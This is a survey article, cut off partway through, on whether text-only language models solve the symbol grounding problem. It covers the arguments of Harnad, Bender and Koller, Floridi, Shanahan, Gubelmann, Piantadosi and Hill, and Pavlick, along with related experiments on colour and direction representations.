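# Do text-only language models solve the symbol grounding problem? The views of philosophers and cognitive scientists

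## What the symbol grounding problem is and why it arises for language models

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can mean something without an outside interpreter if the system using them handles them only by their shape. The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) against the then-prevailing theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, much as a computer does. Language models have revived the question because a model trained only on text can discuss horses at length without ever having seen or touched one. Philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists disagree about whether the word "horse" in its output means anything beyond what readers take it to mean.

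### Harnad's argument

Harnad defined "symbol system" strictly, in eight parts. A symbol system consists of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or states of a computer. Explicit rules, which are themselves strings of tokens, determine how tokens combine, based only on the tokens' shapes. Simple tokens combine into longer strings. The whole system must also be systematically interpretable, so that its strings can stand for objects or describe states of affairs. A thermostat does not qualify because, although one can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", no string of tokens inside it represents that rule.

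People can interpret the symbols in a computer, just as they can interpret the sentences in a book. The meaning of a book's sentences comes from the minds of the people who write and read them. Harnad called such meaning extrinsic, or "parasitic". Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a state or output has whether or not anyone interprets it, and human thoughts appear to have it. Harnad reasoned that if the symbols in a computer have only extrinsic meaning, thinking must involve more than manipulating symbols.

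The argument builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980). In this thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. He answers well enough to pass for a native speaker but understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand Chinese either, and Harnad then asked what would have to be added for the symbols to have meaning of their own.

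Harnad illustrates the problem with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. If you tried to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone, you would look up one string of unfamiliar characters and find only more strings to look up, going round and round on a "merry-go-round". Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps feasible, since cryptologists have done something similar with ancient languages. They could do so because they already had a first language and experience of the world, and could guess what the writers were likely to be writing about. Harnad thought it impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, because nothing you already knew could give any of the characters a meaning.

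Two of the paper's footnotes are more relevant now than they were in 1990. In one, Harnad wrote that the task would be just as impossible with access to the entire body of Chinese literature, including computer programs. Language models learn from something close to this. In the other, he limited the problem to models of the mind. An engineer who wants only good performance has no reason to demand intrinsic meaning, so a capable machine does not by itself refute him. But Harnad suspected a link between grounding and performance, and he took the blunders of the AI programs of his day as symptoms of missing grounding. For example, one kind of program could describe a scene sensibly but fail to recognize that a phone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room.

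Defenders of the symbolic theory replied that symbols get their meaning from connecting the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that working out how to do this is nearly the whole problem of cognition, and sketched a solution that starts from the senses.

Harnad proposed that to tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, a person needs *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that things cast on the sense organs. For horses, these are copies of the many shapes that horses cast on the retina, and the mind compares them by laying one over another. These copies are not enough to recognise something *as* a horse, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, horse into mule and mule into donkey. Recognition requires *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever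 one might confuse with them. People learn most categorical representations from experience, and the name "horse" then attaches to the one for horses.

For Harnad, a name at this stage is only a label, and meaning arises when labels are combined into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" are each tied to the senses in this way, "zebra" can be defined as "horse" and "stripes". A person who knew this definition could then recognize a zebra without having seen one before. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the words that define it, and Harnad thought the rest of a language could be built in the same way from a set of grounded elementary names.

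### From symbols to vectors

Harnad's scheme included neural networks, which are webs of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken as the network learns. He held that they were not symbol systems, because their patterns of activity do not break into parts that recombine according to a formal grammar. He proposed using them to learn categories from the senses. Given many sensory copies and feedback on the right names, a network would find the features that identify a horse.

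Language models are neural networks, but they take in words, whereas the networks Harnad proposed would take in sensory patterns. The term "large language model" has become loose, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sometimes uses it for systems that also process images. The grounding problem is clearest for a text-only model, which is trained on text and not on images, sound or action.

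*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a language model learns. Software splits text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors of the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. Large models have more than a hundred billion parameters. This process is called pre-training, and it is repeated over hundreds of billions of words. Developers usually add post-training, which adjusts the model to favour answers that people or automatic checks have rated as better.

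Pre-training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. "Horse" and "mule" both appear near "stable" and "saddle", so their vectors lie close together. The underlying idea dates from the 1950s, when linguists proposed that one can infer a word's meaning from the words that appear around it. Unlike classical symbols, whose shapes are arbitrary, these vectors have positions that reflect how people use the words.

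That does not obviously help with grounding, because the closeness of "horse" and "mule" in the model is a fact about text, and every step in the computation turns numbers into more numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of how vectors that a system handles only by arithmetic can refer to things in the world without borrowing their meaning from human readers. Harnad's proposed networks would have a causal link to horses through the senses, whereas a text-only model is linked to horses only through what people have written about them. We also cannot credit the meaning of the model's output to a human author, as we can with a photocopy, because a model mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before.

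### The octopus test

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that models trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across by using e. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Intents are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Expressions also have a standing meaning, which stays constant across uses and also connects them to something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of it carries enough information to recover the intents.

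Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on neighbouring islands and exchange messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus, which has never come across a coconut or a rope, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller write that the octopus would fail at this point.

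The story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus has not learned what the words mean, however well it replies. The second is that its ignorance would show in its replies, because people keep saying new things about a changing world and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up. Searle made only the first kind of claim, since he assumed perfect answers and still denied understanding.

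Bender and Koller tested the prediction on GPT-2, a text-only model that OpenAI released in 2019. One of its answers to the bear emergency was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Its completions of "Three plus five equals" included seven, six, ten and five, and one turned into a story. They judged that GPT-2 could not do the sum, and argued that the task was beyond "any pure LM".

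The prediction failed. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 on the same task of predicting text, could do three-digit arithmetic. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that current models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The recent systems are an imperfect test, because Bender and Koller's argument covers only models trained to predict text, and post-training can supply other kinds of information. GPT-3's arithmetic is stronger evidence because its training was of the kind the argument covers. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) points to small models that learned to add integers, and concludes that Bender and Koller underrated what a learner can do by preferring simple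 explanations. Instead of memorising replies, an octopus with that preference could look for the simplest account of the world above the water that would explain the messages, as astronomers did for planets they could not visit.

Text also contains more than the argument assumes. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They thought it could not do this, because code does not show what happens when a computer executes it. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, provided that a human developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

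None of this refutes the first claim. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch, grant that the octopus's messages still *seem* to lack any meaning of their own, though they go on to argue against that intuition. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary that opposes Bender's view, quotes her and Alex Hanna as still denying that models have understanding or communicative intent.

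### How researchers have divided

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in language processing from May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. The survey asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Researchers who took a side were almost evenly split, with 51% agreeing. The figure rose to 67% for a model that could also learn from data such as images. The results cover 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey, those who had co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main venues.

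The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. The sample probably overstates agreement, because Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the membership of the main professional association, and 61% of respondents in the United States agreed, against 31% in Europe. The question also concerned a possible future model, and the organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined.

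Later surveys asked about knowledge and intelligence rather than understanding. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), 54% of philosophers denied that language models know things and 11% affirmed it, while the figures for computer scientists were 31% and 34%. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, found that 29% of 303 researchers considered current systems intelligent. Neither survey updates the 2022 result, since a person can think a system is intelligent and deny that it understands, or the reverse.

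### Meaning, reference and understanding

The debate about grounding conflates three questions. The first is whether a model's words have meaning that does not depend on a reader. The second is whether they refer, so that "horse" in the model's output picks out horses. The third is whether the model understands what it produces.

On some views, meaning and reference are separable. Someone who knew from a dictionary that a zebra is a striped horse, and could draw all the right conclusions from that, would know part of what "zebra" means without being able to say which animals the word stands for. Conversely, Harnad accepted that a horse-detector has a straightforward causal link to horses, but denied that its label means anything until the label can be used in descriptions.

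Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about the world, but they decline to say whether the model understands anything, because they doubt that such states are enough for understanding. Bender and Koller tie understanding more closely to meaning. They define meaning as the link between words and what speakers intend, and understanding as recovering that intention. A philosopher can therefore accept that a model's words refer to horses and still agree with Bender and Koller that the model doesn't understand those words.

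## The case that text alone cannot ground words

Harnad still holds that text alone cannot give words meaning, and he now applies this argument to language models in *Language writ large* (2025), a long written exchange with GPT-4, and in a December 2025 blog post, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*. He restricts the problem to content words such as "cat", which stand for things one can point to or interact with. Function words such as "if" stand for nothing, and he accepts that a learner can pick up their use from text. This exempts few words, since by his count content words make up at least 95% of the vocabulary.

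### Learning from things and learning from words

*Direct grounding* is Harnad's term for learning a category by trial and error with its members. His example is a person shipwrecked on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. The mushrooms vary in features such as colour, shape and smell, and nothing obvious marks the safe ones. The castaway gradually learns which features separate the edible from the toxic by eating some and finding out which cause illness. Animals and infants learn this way without any words. For Harnad, having a category means being able to "do the right thing with the right kind of thing", and learning its name afterwards is trivial.

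Through *indirect grounding*, the castaway can learn which mushrooms are edible from a description, without getting stomach aches from trying them. Someone who already knows the mushrooms might say that the edible ones have white gills. This helps only if the castaway knows what "white" and "gills" stand for, either from experience or from earlier descriptions. Those descriptions also consisted of words, so Harnad argues that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down" and that the castaway must have learned some words directly from the things they stand for.

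Harnad says that a text-only model has neither direct nor indirect grounding. A description can ground a new word only for a learner who already has other grounded words, and the model starts with none. More text only gives it more ungrounded words. Harnad contrasts this with Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear but grounded enough words by touching and handling things to learn the rest through language.

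The grounding requirement applies to the learner, not the teacher. People learn new words from dictionaries, which understand nothing, and Harnad thinks they can learn from a language model in the same way. So for him, a model's ability to explain "zebra" well enough to teach a child is no evidence that the word means anything to the model.

### How many words need direct grounding

Harnad and his co-workers have calculated how few words a person would need to know before a dictionary could supply the rest. They treat the dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each content word to every word it helps to define. Circular definitions form loops in this network. If "good" means "not bad" and "bad" means "not good", a reader who knows neither word cannot learn them from the dictionary, but a reader who has learned one from experience can get the other from its definition. A *minimal grounding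 set* is the smallest set of words that includes at least one from every loop, which mathematicians call a minimum feedback vertex set. Someone who knows those words can learn all the others by looking them up in an order where each definition uses only words they already know.

The smallest sets contain about 1,000 words. A dictionary has many such sets, just as either "good" or "bad" would do in the example, and they all lie within a core of about a tenth of the dictionary. Words deeper in this structure tend to be more frequent, and children tend to learn them earlier, though Harnad calls the correlation mild. He also warns against concluding that a child needs to ground only 1,000 words. Lexicographers write for adults who already have a language, and children learn far more than the minimum from experience, including many categories they cannot yet name.

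The calculation supports Harnad's claim that some words must get their meaning from something other than definitions, since definitions alone go in circles. It does not establish the separate premise that this meaning must come from the senses. The network also covers only definitions, whereas a language model learns from every kind of sentence in which people use a word. Harnad answers that patterns of use can teach function words but not what a content word stands for.

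### The verbal and the robotic Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed to judge a machine by whether people exchanging written messages with it could tell it from a human being. Harnad calls this the verbal Turing test, or T2, and requires the machine to do everything with words that a normal person can, for a lifetime. His robotic test, T3, adds everything a person can do with the things the words stand for. A machine that passes T3 can recognise a cat, feed it and stroke it as well as talk about it.

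Harnad prefers the robotic test because Searle's Chinese Room argument does not work against it. The man in the room can carry out a conversational program by hand, but he cannot become a robot by following a rulebook, because seeing and grasping are physical processes.

In the December post, Harnad grants that language models pass the verbal Turing test but says they do so by cheating. Turing did not consider a machine that could draw on nearly everything people have written. Harnad compares this writing to "crib notes" and thinks Turing would have disallowed it because a machine that relies on it is not a working model of how people think and speak.

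In 1990, Harnad took blunders as a symptom of missing grounding. Such blunders are much harder to find in language models, and he admits that the models' abilities surprised him. But his case now rests on a test that a text-only model cannot take, so no improvement in what these models write could change his mind. A critic could also ask why the charge of cheating would not apply to a robot trained on an enormous record of human movement.

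Harnad does not think that attaching a camera and arms to a language model would be enough to ground its words. When he presented his argument at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replied that the models have "another kind" of understanding, and that developers were already extending the same methods to sensory input. Harnad answers that linking a camera to a list of named categories yields only a "toy" ability. He says a robot would have to learn its categories from the ground up, and could then consult the language model as a person consults an encyclopedia. Harnad thus says where grounding must come from, but it is less clear why a machine must learn from the senses before it learns from text. If a machine learned from text first and later learned to handle cats as well as we do, Harnad would need a further reason to say that its word "cat" was still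 ungrounded.

### Harnad's hunches about why the models do so well

If the words in a language model are ungrounded, its success needs another explanation. Harnad offers nine "hunches" about helpful constraints that very large amounts of text might contain. He has not tested them, and suggests only that some may explain part of the success.

One hunch is that language resembles the world at a very large scale. The overall pattern of what people say and don't say might resemble what they are talking about, even though neither the word "cat" nor the sentence "the cat is on the mat" looks like what it describes. Only a system with billions of sentences could detect such a resemblance.

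Another of Harnad's hunches draws on colour vision, in which two shades of green look more alike than a green and a blue that are equally far apart in wavelength. People who learn a difficult category, such as cancerous cells, show a weaker version of this effect. Members of the category come to look slightly more like each other and slightly less like non-members. Neural networks that learn categories show the same effect in their internal representations, although they perceive nothing. Harnad wonders whether a similar effect occurs when a model learns categories from verbal descriptions, and whether it partly makes up for the model's missing senses.

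Harnad takes another idea from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Speakers never break certain rules of grammar, and Chomsky has suggested that this may be because a sentence that broke them would not express a possible thought. If so, all human text obeys the laws of thought, and a model trained on it would pick up some of them. The other six hunches range from regularities of grammar and style to the ways people's verbal learning builds on their sensory learning.

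The idea that language resembles the world brings Harnad close to some of his opponents. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human like intelligence*, argue that a powerful enough learner exposed to language acquires a compressed model of the world, including many of the concepts and causal relations that support human thought. Harnad could accept much of this and still deny that the words are grounded, because a model can match the structure of the world without determining which things its words refer to.

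### Grounding borrowed from people

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors Jia and Tohmé reach a similar conclusion with a more formal argument in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using text that people have already grounded.

They compare two ways a person in a situation *h*, with certain knowledge and a certain question, can arrive at statements about the world. The person can interpret reliable texts, which yields a set of propositions P_human(*h*), or prompt a model and interpret its output, which yields P_AI(*h*). The model's answer is sound if P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*), meaning it contains nothing the person could not have drawn from the reliable texts. Anything extra is a hallucination. For example, when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy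 for bereaved travellers, it added a proposition that the airline's documents did not support.

The diagram also has an arrow for experience, which runs directly from people to the world. The model's route has no such arrow, and the human user performs its last step, reading the output as a claim about Paris or snow. Floridi and colleagues illustrate the difference with the truism that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. People can check the quoted sentence against the snow itself, but a model, they argue, can only go from quoted sentences to more quoted sentences, which they call "re-quotation".

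The formalism makes the position precise but does not prove it. Floridi and colleagues drew the diagram without an arrow from the model to the world, so it assumes the disputed claim that training on text creates no such connection. They count reading reliable historical documents among the ways a human author can be connected to Paris. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France learned it from others, and a critic can ask why reading connects them to the city but does not connect a model. Floridi and colleagues would reply that human readers also perceive and act, and that other people can hold them to account for what they say.

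Harnad responded in the December post. He agrees that the models lack grounding and that they learn from text about the world rather than from the world itself. But he objects to the word "circumvent", because in his view the models have not found a way around the problem and are only cheating on the Turing test. He also thinks the experience arrow leaves out too much, since grounding requires being able to act on things and learn from mistakes, as well as receiving input from things and naming them. So he would ask whether a system has learned enough categories in this way to make up a minimal grounding set, rather than whether it has "access" to the world in general.

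### Shanahan's advice on how to talk about language models

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, also stresses how much language models differ from people, but he focuses on the words we use to describe the models. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) considers a model that is given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and answers "Neil Armstrong". He writes that, in an important sense, we are asking the model which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the vast body of public text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. We ask the same kind of question when we enter "Twinkle twinkle" and get "little star", and the model does the same thing whether its answer states a fact or completes a rhyme.

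Shanahan distinguishes this "bare-bones" model, which only predicts the next token, from the chatbot system that developers build around it. Developers add software that manages the turns of a conversation, and they may begin the text with a hidden introduction that presents it as a dialogue between a user and a knowledgeable assistant. Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to say that the bare model believes Burundi is south of Rwanda. Knowing which words usually follow "the country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing a fact about the world.

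It makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but for a simple chatbot Shanahan still answered no in 2022. A system believes something about the world in the full sense only if it can revise what it holds in response to evidence from the world. A person who doubts the answer about Burundi can look at a map, ask someone or go there. Shanahan found talk of belief more persuasive for a system that regularly consulted outside sources and corrected itself. He was wary of models that also process images, because a system might say "dog" when it has only detected a kennel.

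Many readers took this to mean that a language model is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading and regrets some of his phrasing. Following the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he asks when it is appropriate to use a word and avoids claims about what a thing really is. He suggests that the word "belief" belongs to everyday situations such as one person asking whether a pot is full of water and another going to look and reporting back. A simple chatbot cannot do this. Systems that take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot come progressively closer, and the need for caution in using the word gradually lessens.

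Unlike Harnad, Shanahan takes no particular stand on whether the models' words have meaning. He remarks only in a footnote that they lack Harnad's kind of grounding except "indirectly and parasitically" through the people who wrote the text. Harnad holds that a language model given a camera and a few robotic skills is as ungrounded as before, whereas Shanahan holds that each addition makes it somewhat more natural to speak of beliefs. Shanahan also wrote in 2022 that the model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the word sequences it predicts. This sentence is harder to read as advice about usage, because it makes a claim about how the models work that experiments could count against.

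### Could there be thought without senses?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a being with no senses could still think. If he is right, a text-only model's lack of perception does not show that it cannot think.

In his dispute with Bengio, Harnad conceded that the symbols of formal mathematics get whatever meaning they have from the rules for using them. A being without senses that thinks about numbers is therefore less of a problem for him than one that thinks about cats. To think about cats, it would need some connection to them that does not depend on the senses. Chalmers's conclusion puts pressure on Harnad to show that no such connection is possible. It does not show that language models have one, and a model could fail to think for reasons unrelated to its lack of senses.

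### Does the problem rest on a mistaken theory?

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the symbol grounding problem does not arise for language models. He traces the problem to the theory Harnad was criticising in 1990, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's proposal that people think in an unconscious inner language. The problem does arise for the symbols of this inner language, because nobody speaks it and so no community of speakers can give them meaning.

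English words, by contrast, have users, and in Gubelmann's view the problem arises for them only if one thinks that a word gets its meaning by being matched with an object. He prefers a pragmatic theory, taken mainly from the philosopher Robert Brandom, in which meaning comes from shared norms about correct and incorrect use. "This is a dog" means something because English speakers have norms for making claims with it, and "tkr br drkg" means nothing because nobody has norms for using it that way. These norms leave patterns in text, from which a model could infer them. Gubelmann adds that his theory predicts no fixed limit to what the models can do with language, and that their progress since 2020 fits this prediction better than it fits Bender and Koller's.

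One could object that the vectors inside the model also need meaning, so the grounding problem arises again there. Gubelmann replies that a neural network contains no symbols unless we have some reason to posit them. Fodor posited an inner language to explain why human thought is systematic, so that people who can draw one inference can draw others of the same form. Gubelmann saw no good evidence in 2024 that language models reason this way, and he accepts that the question would be open again if there were decisive reasons to posit such symbols. Since then, models have come to excel at olympiad mathematics and can evidently sustain long chains of valid inference. Gubelmann can therefore no longer rely on their being poor at it, though they might do it without anything like Fodor's inner language.

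Harnad replied to Gubelmann in a blog post, *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, complaining that Gubelmann seems to have read only the 1990 paper. He says that meaning and understanding are questions about minds, not about how well a tool works. In his view, understanding words and meaning them requires being able to detect and interact with the things they stand for, at least for a minimal grounding set of words. This mostly restates the view that Gubelmann rejects. Harnad argues more fully in his reply to Bengio. He accepts there that use is enough for function words and formal mathematics, but says that knowing how "cat" is used is no substitute for knowing which things are cats.

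Gubelmann's own example supports Harnad. One norm for "this is a dog" is that speakers should say it of dogs and not of foxes, and following that norm requires being able to tell them apart. A text-only model can learn what people infer from "dog" and how they define it, but it cannot apply the word to an animal in front of it. So on a pragmatic theory, it might master many of the norms that give "dog" its meaning and still lack some of the most basic ones.

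Floridi and colleagues also draw on Brandom's theory but reach the opposite conclusion. They stress that a speaker who makes a claim takes responsibility for it and can be asked to give reasons. They conclude that language models lack this kind of grounding as well, because it requires genuine agency. Gubelmann's argument shows at most that a model can learn a community's norms from its writings, which is different from being answerable to them. A pragmatist still has to decide whether a model that has learned the norms is thereby taking part in the practice.

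## The case that meaning lies in relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think a word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts, as in inference and explanation. They disagree with Harnad and with Bender and Koller, who hold that a word such as "cat" means nothing to a system that cannot connect it to anything outside language. Gubelmann also ties meaning to use, but he looks to the norms of a community rather than to relations between the states inside a mind or a model.

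### Piantadosi and Hill's argument

One can set out their argument in six steps:

1. Many words have a meaning but no referent, and even when a word does refer to something, its referents do not settle what it means.
2. Meaning comes mainly from conceptual role instead.
3. A concept's role in a system consists of relations between the system's internal states.
4. Text contains evidence of these relations, because people used their concepts to write it.
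5. Language models trained on text have acquired many of the same relations.
6. Language models therefore probably have an important part of what people have when they know what words mean.

"Justice" has a meaning, but one cannot point to an object it refers to. People also understand "aphid-sized accordion", although no such instrument exists. Piantadosi and Hill think that reference matters less than one might expect even for ordinary objects like postage stamps. They imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, and stamps that intelligent ants make out of pheromones. Nobody considers such cases when learning the word, yet we can see they would all be stamps. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The concept depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and it changes when they do. For example, once credit cards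 became a way of paying, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

Another example, which they take from the philosopher Ned Block, is the physical law f = ma. It relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Most people can say very little about what forces and masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about f = ma still seem meaningful.

Harnad could accept most of these examples. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" the way we understand his "zebra", by combining words that do refer to things, here "aphid" and "accordion". The concept of a stamp depends on the concepts of letters and payment, but a person may have learned those by handling envelopes and coins. The examples count against the view that every word needs a referent of its own, but they are compatible with Harnad's view that *some* words must get their meaning from experience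 and the others get theirs from those words.

### Why look inside the model, and why text might be enough

If meaning consists of relations between internal states, we cannot determine whether a model's states have meaning from its architecture, its text-only training data, or its training task of predicting the next word. We would need to know how the states relate to each other, such as how the state for "stamp" relates to the state for "letter". Piantadosi and Hill give the example of a symbol for AND, which means logical conjunction only if it combines in the right way with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE. A neural network could learn states that combine this way without anyone building them in, but we would have to examine the network to find out whether it had.

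They compare learning concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. This is possible because gravity produced the movements, just as human concepts produced the text. They also cite a 1980 mathematical result showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with several dimensions from a record of a single changing quantity. The result suggests that our intuitions about what a learner could extract from text are unreliable, though it does not prove that text reveals human concepts.

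Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of conceptual role, which matters for some concepts and not for others, much as colour does. They expect that senses and the ability to act would enrich a model's concepts, and might be needed for the most human-like understanding. But they think those concepts would already have some meaning without them. "Water" already had a meaning before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and the discovery added to it. Similarly, they say that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but may have other parts.

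### The objection that relations never reach the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that relating representations to one another never gets a system off the "representational carousel". If "stamp" gets its meaning from "letter" and "payment", we still have to explain what connects those words to actual letters and payments. They allow an exception for the few words like "and". Someone who can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and can infer the whole from its two parts, arguably knows everything about what "and" means. The word does not stand for anything in the world, so a model that has learned these inferences may be missing nothing about its meaning.

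Piantadosi and Hill could reply that asking how "stamp" refers to stamps assumes what they deny, since they claim that the word can have much of its meaning without referring. But if "cat" in a model's output does not refer to cats, then the sentence "cats have four legs" is not about cats, and it is hard to see how it could be true or false. Many people who say that a model's words have meaning also want to say that its sentences are about things and can be true or false.

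They also give a more ambitious reply, that having the right relations "allows you to determine the reference". If so, a large enough network of relations would determine what its concepts refer to in the world.

### Can structure show what words refer to?

The following illustration tests that idea. Suppose a model places four unfamiliar words on a line, at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7, and four shades of grey lie at the same positions on a scale of lightness. You know the distances between the words and the distances between the shades, but not which word names which shade. You can work it out, because each position has its own set of distances to the other three:

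| Position | Distances to the others |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3, 7 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 7 | 4, 6, 7 |

If the words and the shades are instead at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, both end positions have distances of 1, 2 and 3 to the others, and both middle positions have distances of 1, 1 and 2. The distances don't show whether the words run from dark to light or from light to dark. Once you know which shade one word names, you can work out the rest.

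An uneven structure can be enough to match words to things without any examples, and a symmetrical one may need only a few. This helps Piantadosi and Hill, since a human vocabulary is very large and very uneven. But in both cases someone had already decided to compare the words with shades of grey. Four villages at 0, 1, 3 and 7 kilometres along a road would match the words just as well. Similarly, f = ma has the same form as the law that voltage equals current times resistance. Further relations could rule out the villages, for example if one of the words is related to "night" and "coal", but we would have to match those words to something too. Structure can settle which word goes with which thing only once we have chosen a part of the world to compare the words with.

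### Pavlick's case for waiting

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick thinks it is too early to say what language models cannot represent. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), she asks whether they could serve as scientific models of how adults understand language. Critics usually point to tasks that the models fail. Pavlick replies with cognitive science's distinction between performance (how well a system does on a task) and competence (its underlying ability). She argues that we can learn little from either failures or successes until we know which representations produced them. She deliberately defends what she takes to be the minority view, but concludes only that the debate is still open.

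Critics often argue that neural networks lack symbols, meaning separate parts that a system can reuse, as "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo" reuse the same three parts. Pavlick responded with experiments on how networks represent information internally. Her group trained image networks to name arrangements such as "dax", each of which combined a shape, a layout and a type of line. Nobody taught the networks these features separately, but the networks came to represent a circle in the same way in different arrangements, and the researchers could remove information about shape without disturbing information about layout. Other researchers edited a language model so that it represented Pierre Curie's field as medicine, and its predictions about his achievements changed to match, which suggests that the model was using the representation and not just storing it. Pavlick admitted that there was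 no comparable evidence yet for logical inference.

The other criticism is that the models lack grounding. Pavlick first separates grounding from the intention to communicate, which Bender and Koller make central to meaning. If you invent a notation to work out a problem, its symbols mean something even if you never use them to communicate. She then describes how a text-only model's words might have meaning, either through their conceptual role or through a chain of speakers that leads back to the thing itself. Her readers have never met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, but they can refer to her because they got the name from someone who has. A model that reads what people have written about red things might belong to such a chain too. Pavlick does not choose between these accounts.

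She also suggests that if the concepts a model learns from text have the same structure as those of a system with senses, any computation on one set could in principle be carried out on the other. It would then be hard to say what difference grounding makes to how the system works.

### Colours and directions

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, including Pavlick (2021), tested this idea on colour. Using data from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples, they placed the 18 most common colour words in a space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then took the vectors for the same words from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models released between 2018 and 2020. Comparing the words in pairs, they checked whether words for colours that look alike also have similar vectors.

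The two spaces correspond, but only roughly. When the colour words appeared in sentences, each model's best layer reached a rank correlation between 0.19 and 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both spaces rank all the pairs in the same order. The models placed violet near purple and lavender and far from olive, but they did not reliably reproduce the finer order within such groups. FastText, an older and simpler kind of word vector, scored 0.23, so much of this structure can be learned from basic patterns of word use.

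Abdou and colleagues got stronger results when they fitted a formula that converts a model's vectors into positions in the colour space. It explained 76 to 78 percentage points more of the variation than the same method did with the colours shuffled. However, fitting the formula requires many examples of which vectors go with which colours. They tested it on held-out samples, but few of these were entirely new, because neighbouring samples often have the same names. The result shows that the models contain information about colour, but not that anyone could match the words to colours from structure alone.

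The models did worse on words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death". Pavlick counts such mismatches with perception as support for conceptual role theory, because the role of "red" includes more than how red things look. That is reasonable, but the theory is harder to test if matches and mismatches both count as support.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model could work out the rest from a few examples, as in the evenly spaced illustration. They tested GPT-3, from 2020, and four smaller GPT-2 models. They represented each direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so that a 1 at the top right stood for "northeast", and each colour as three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. A model might be given examples of north and east and then have to name south and west. For colours,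 it was given 63 examples, mostly from one region such as the reds, and then had to name colours outside that region.

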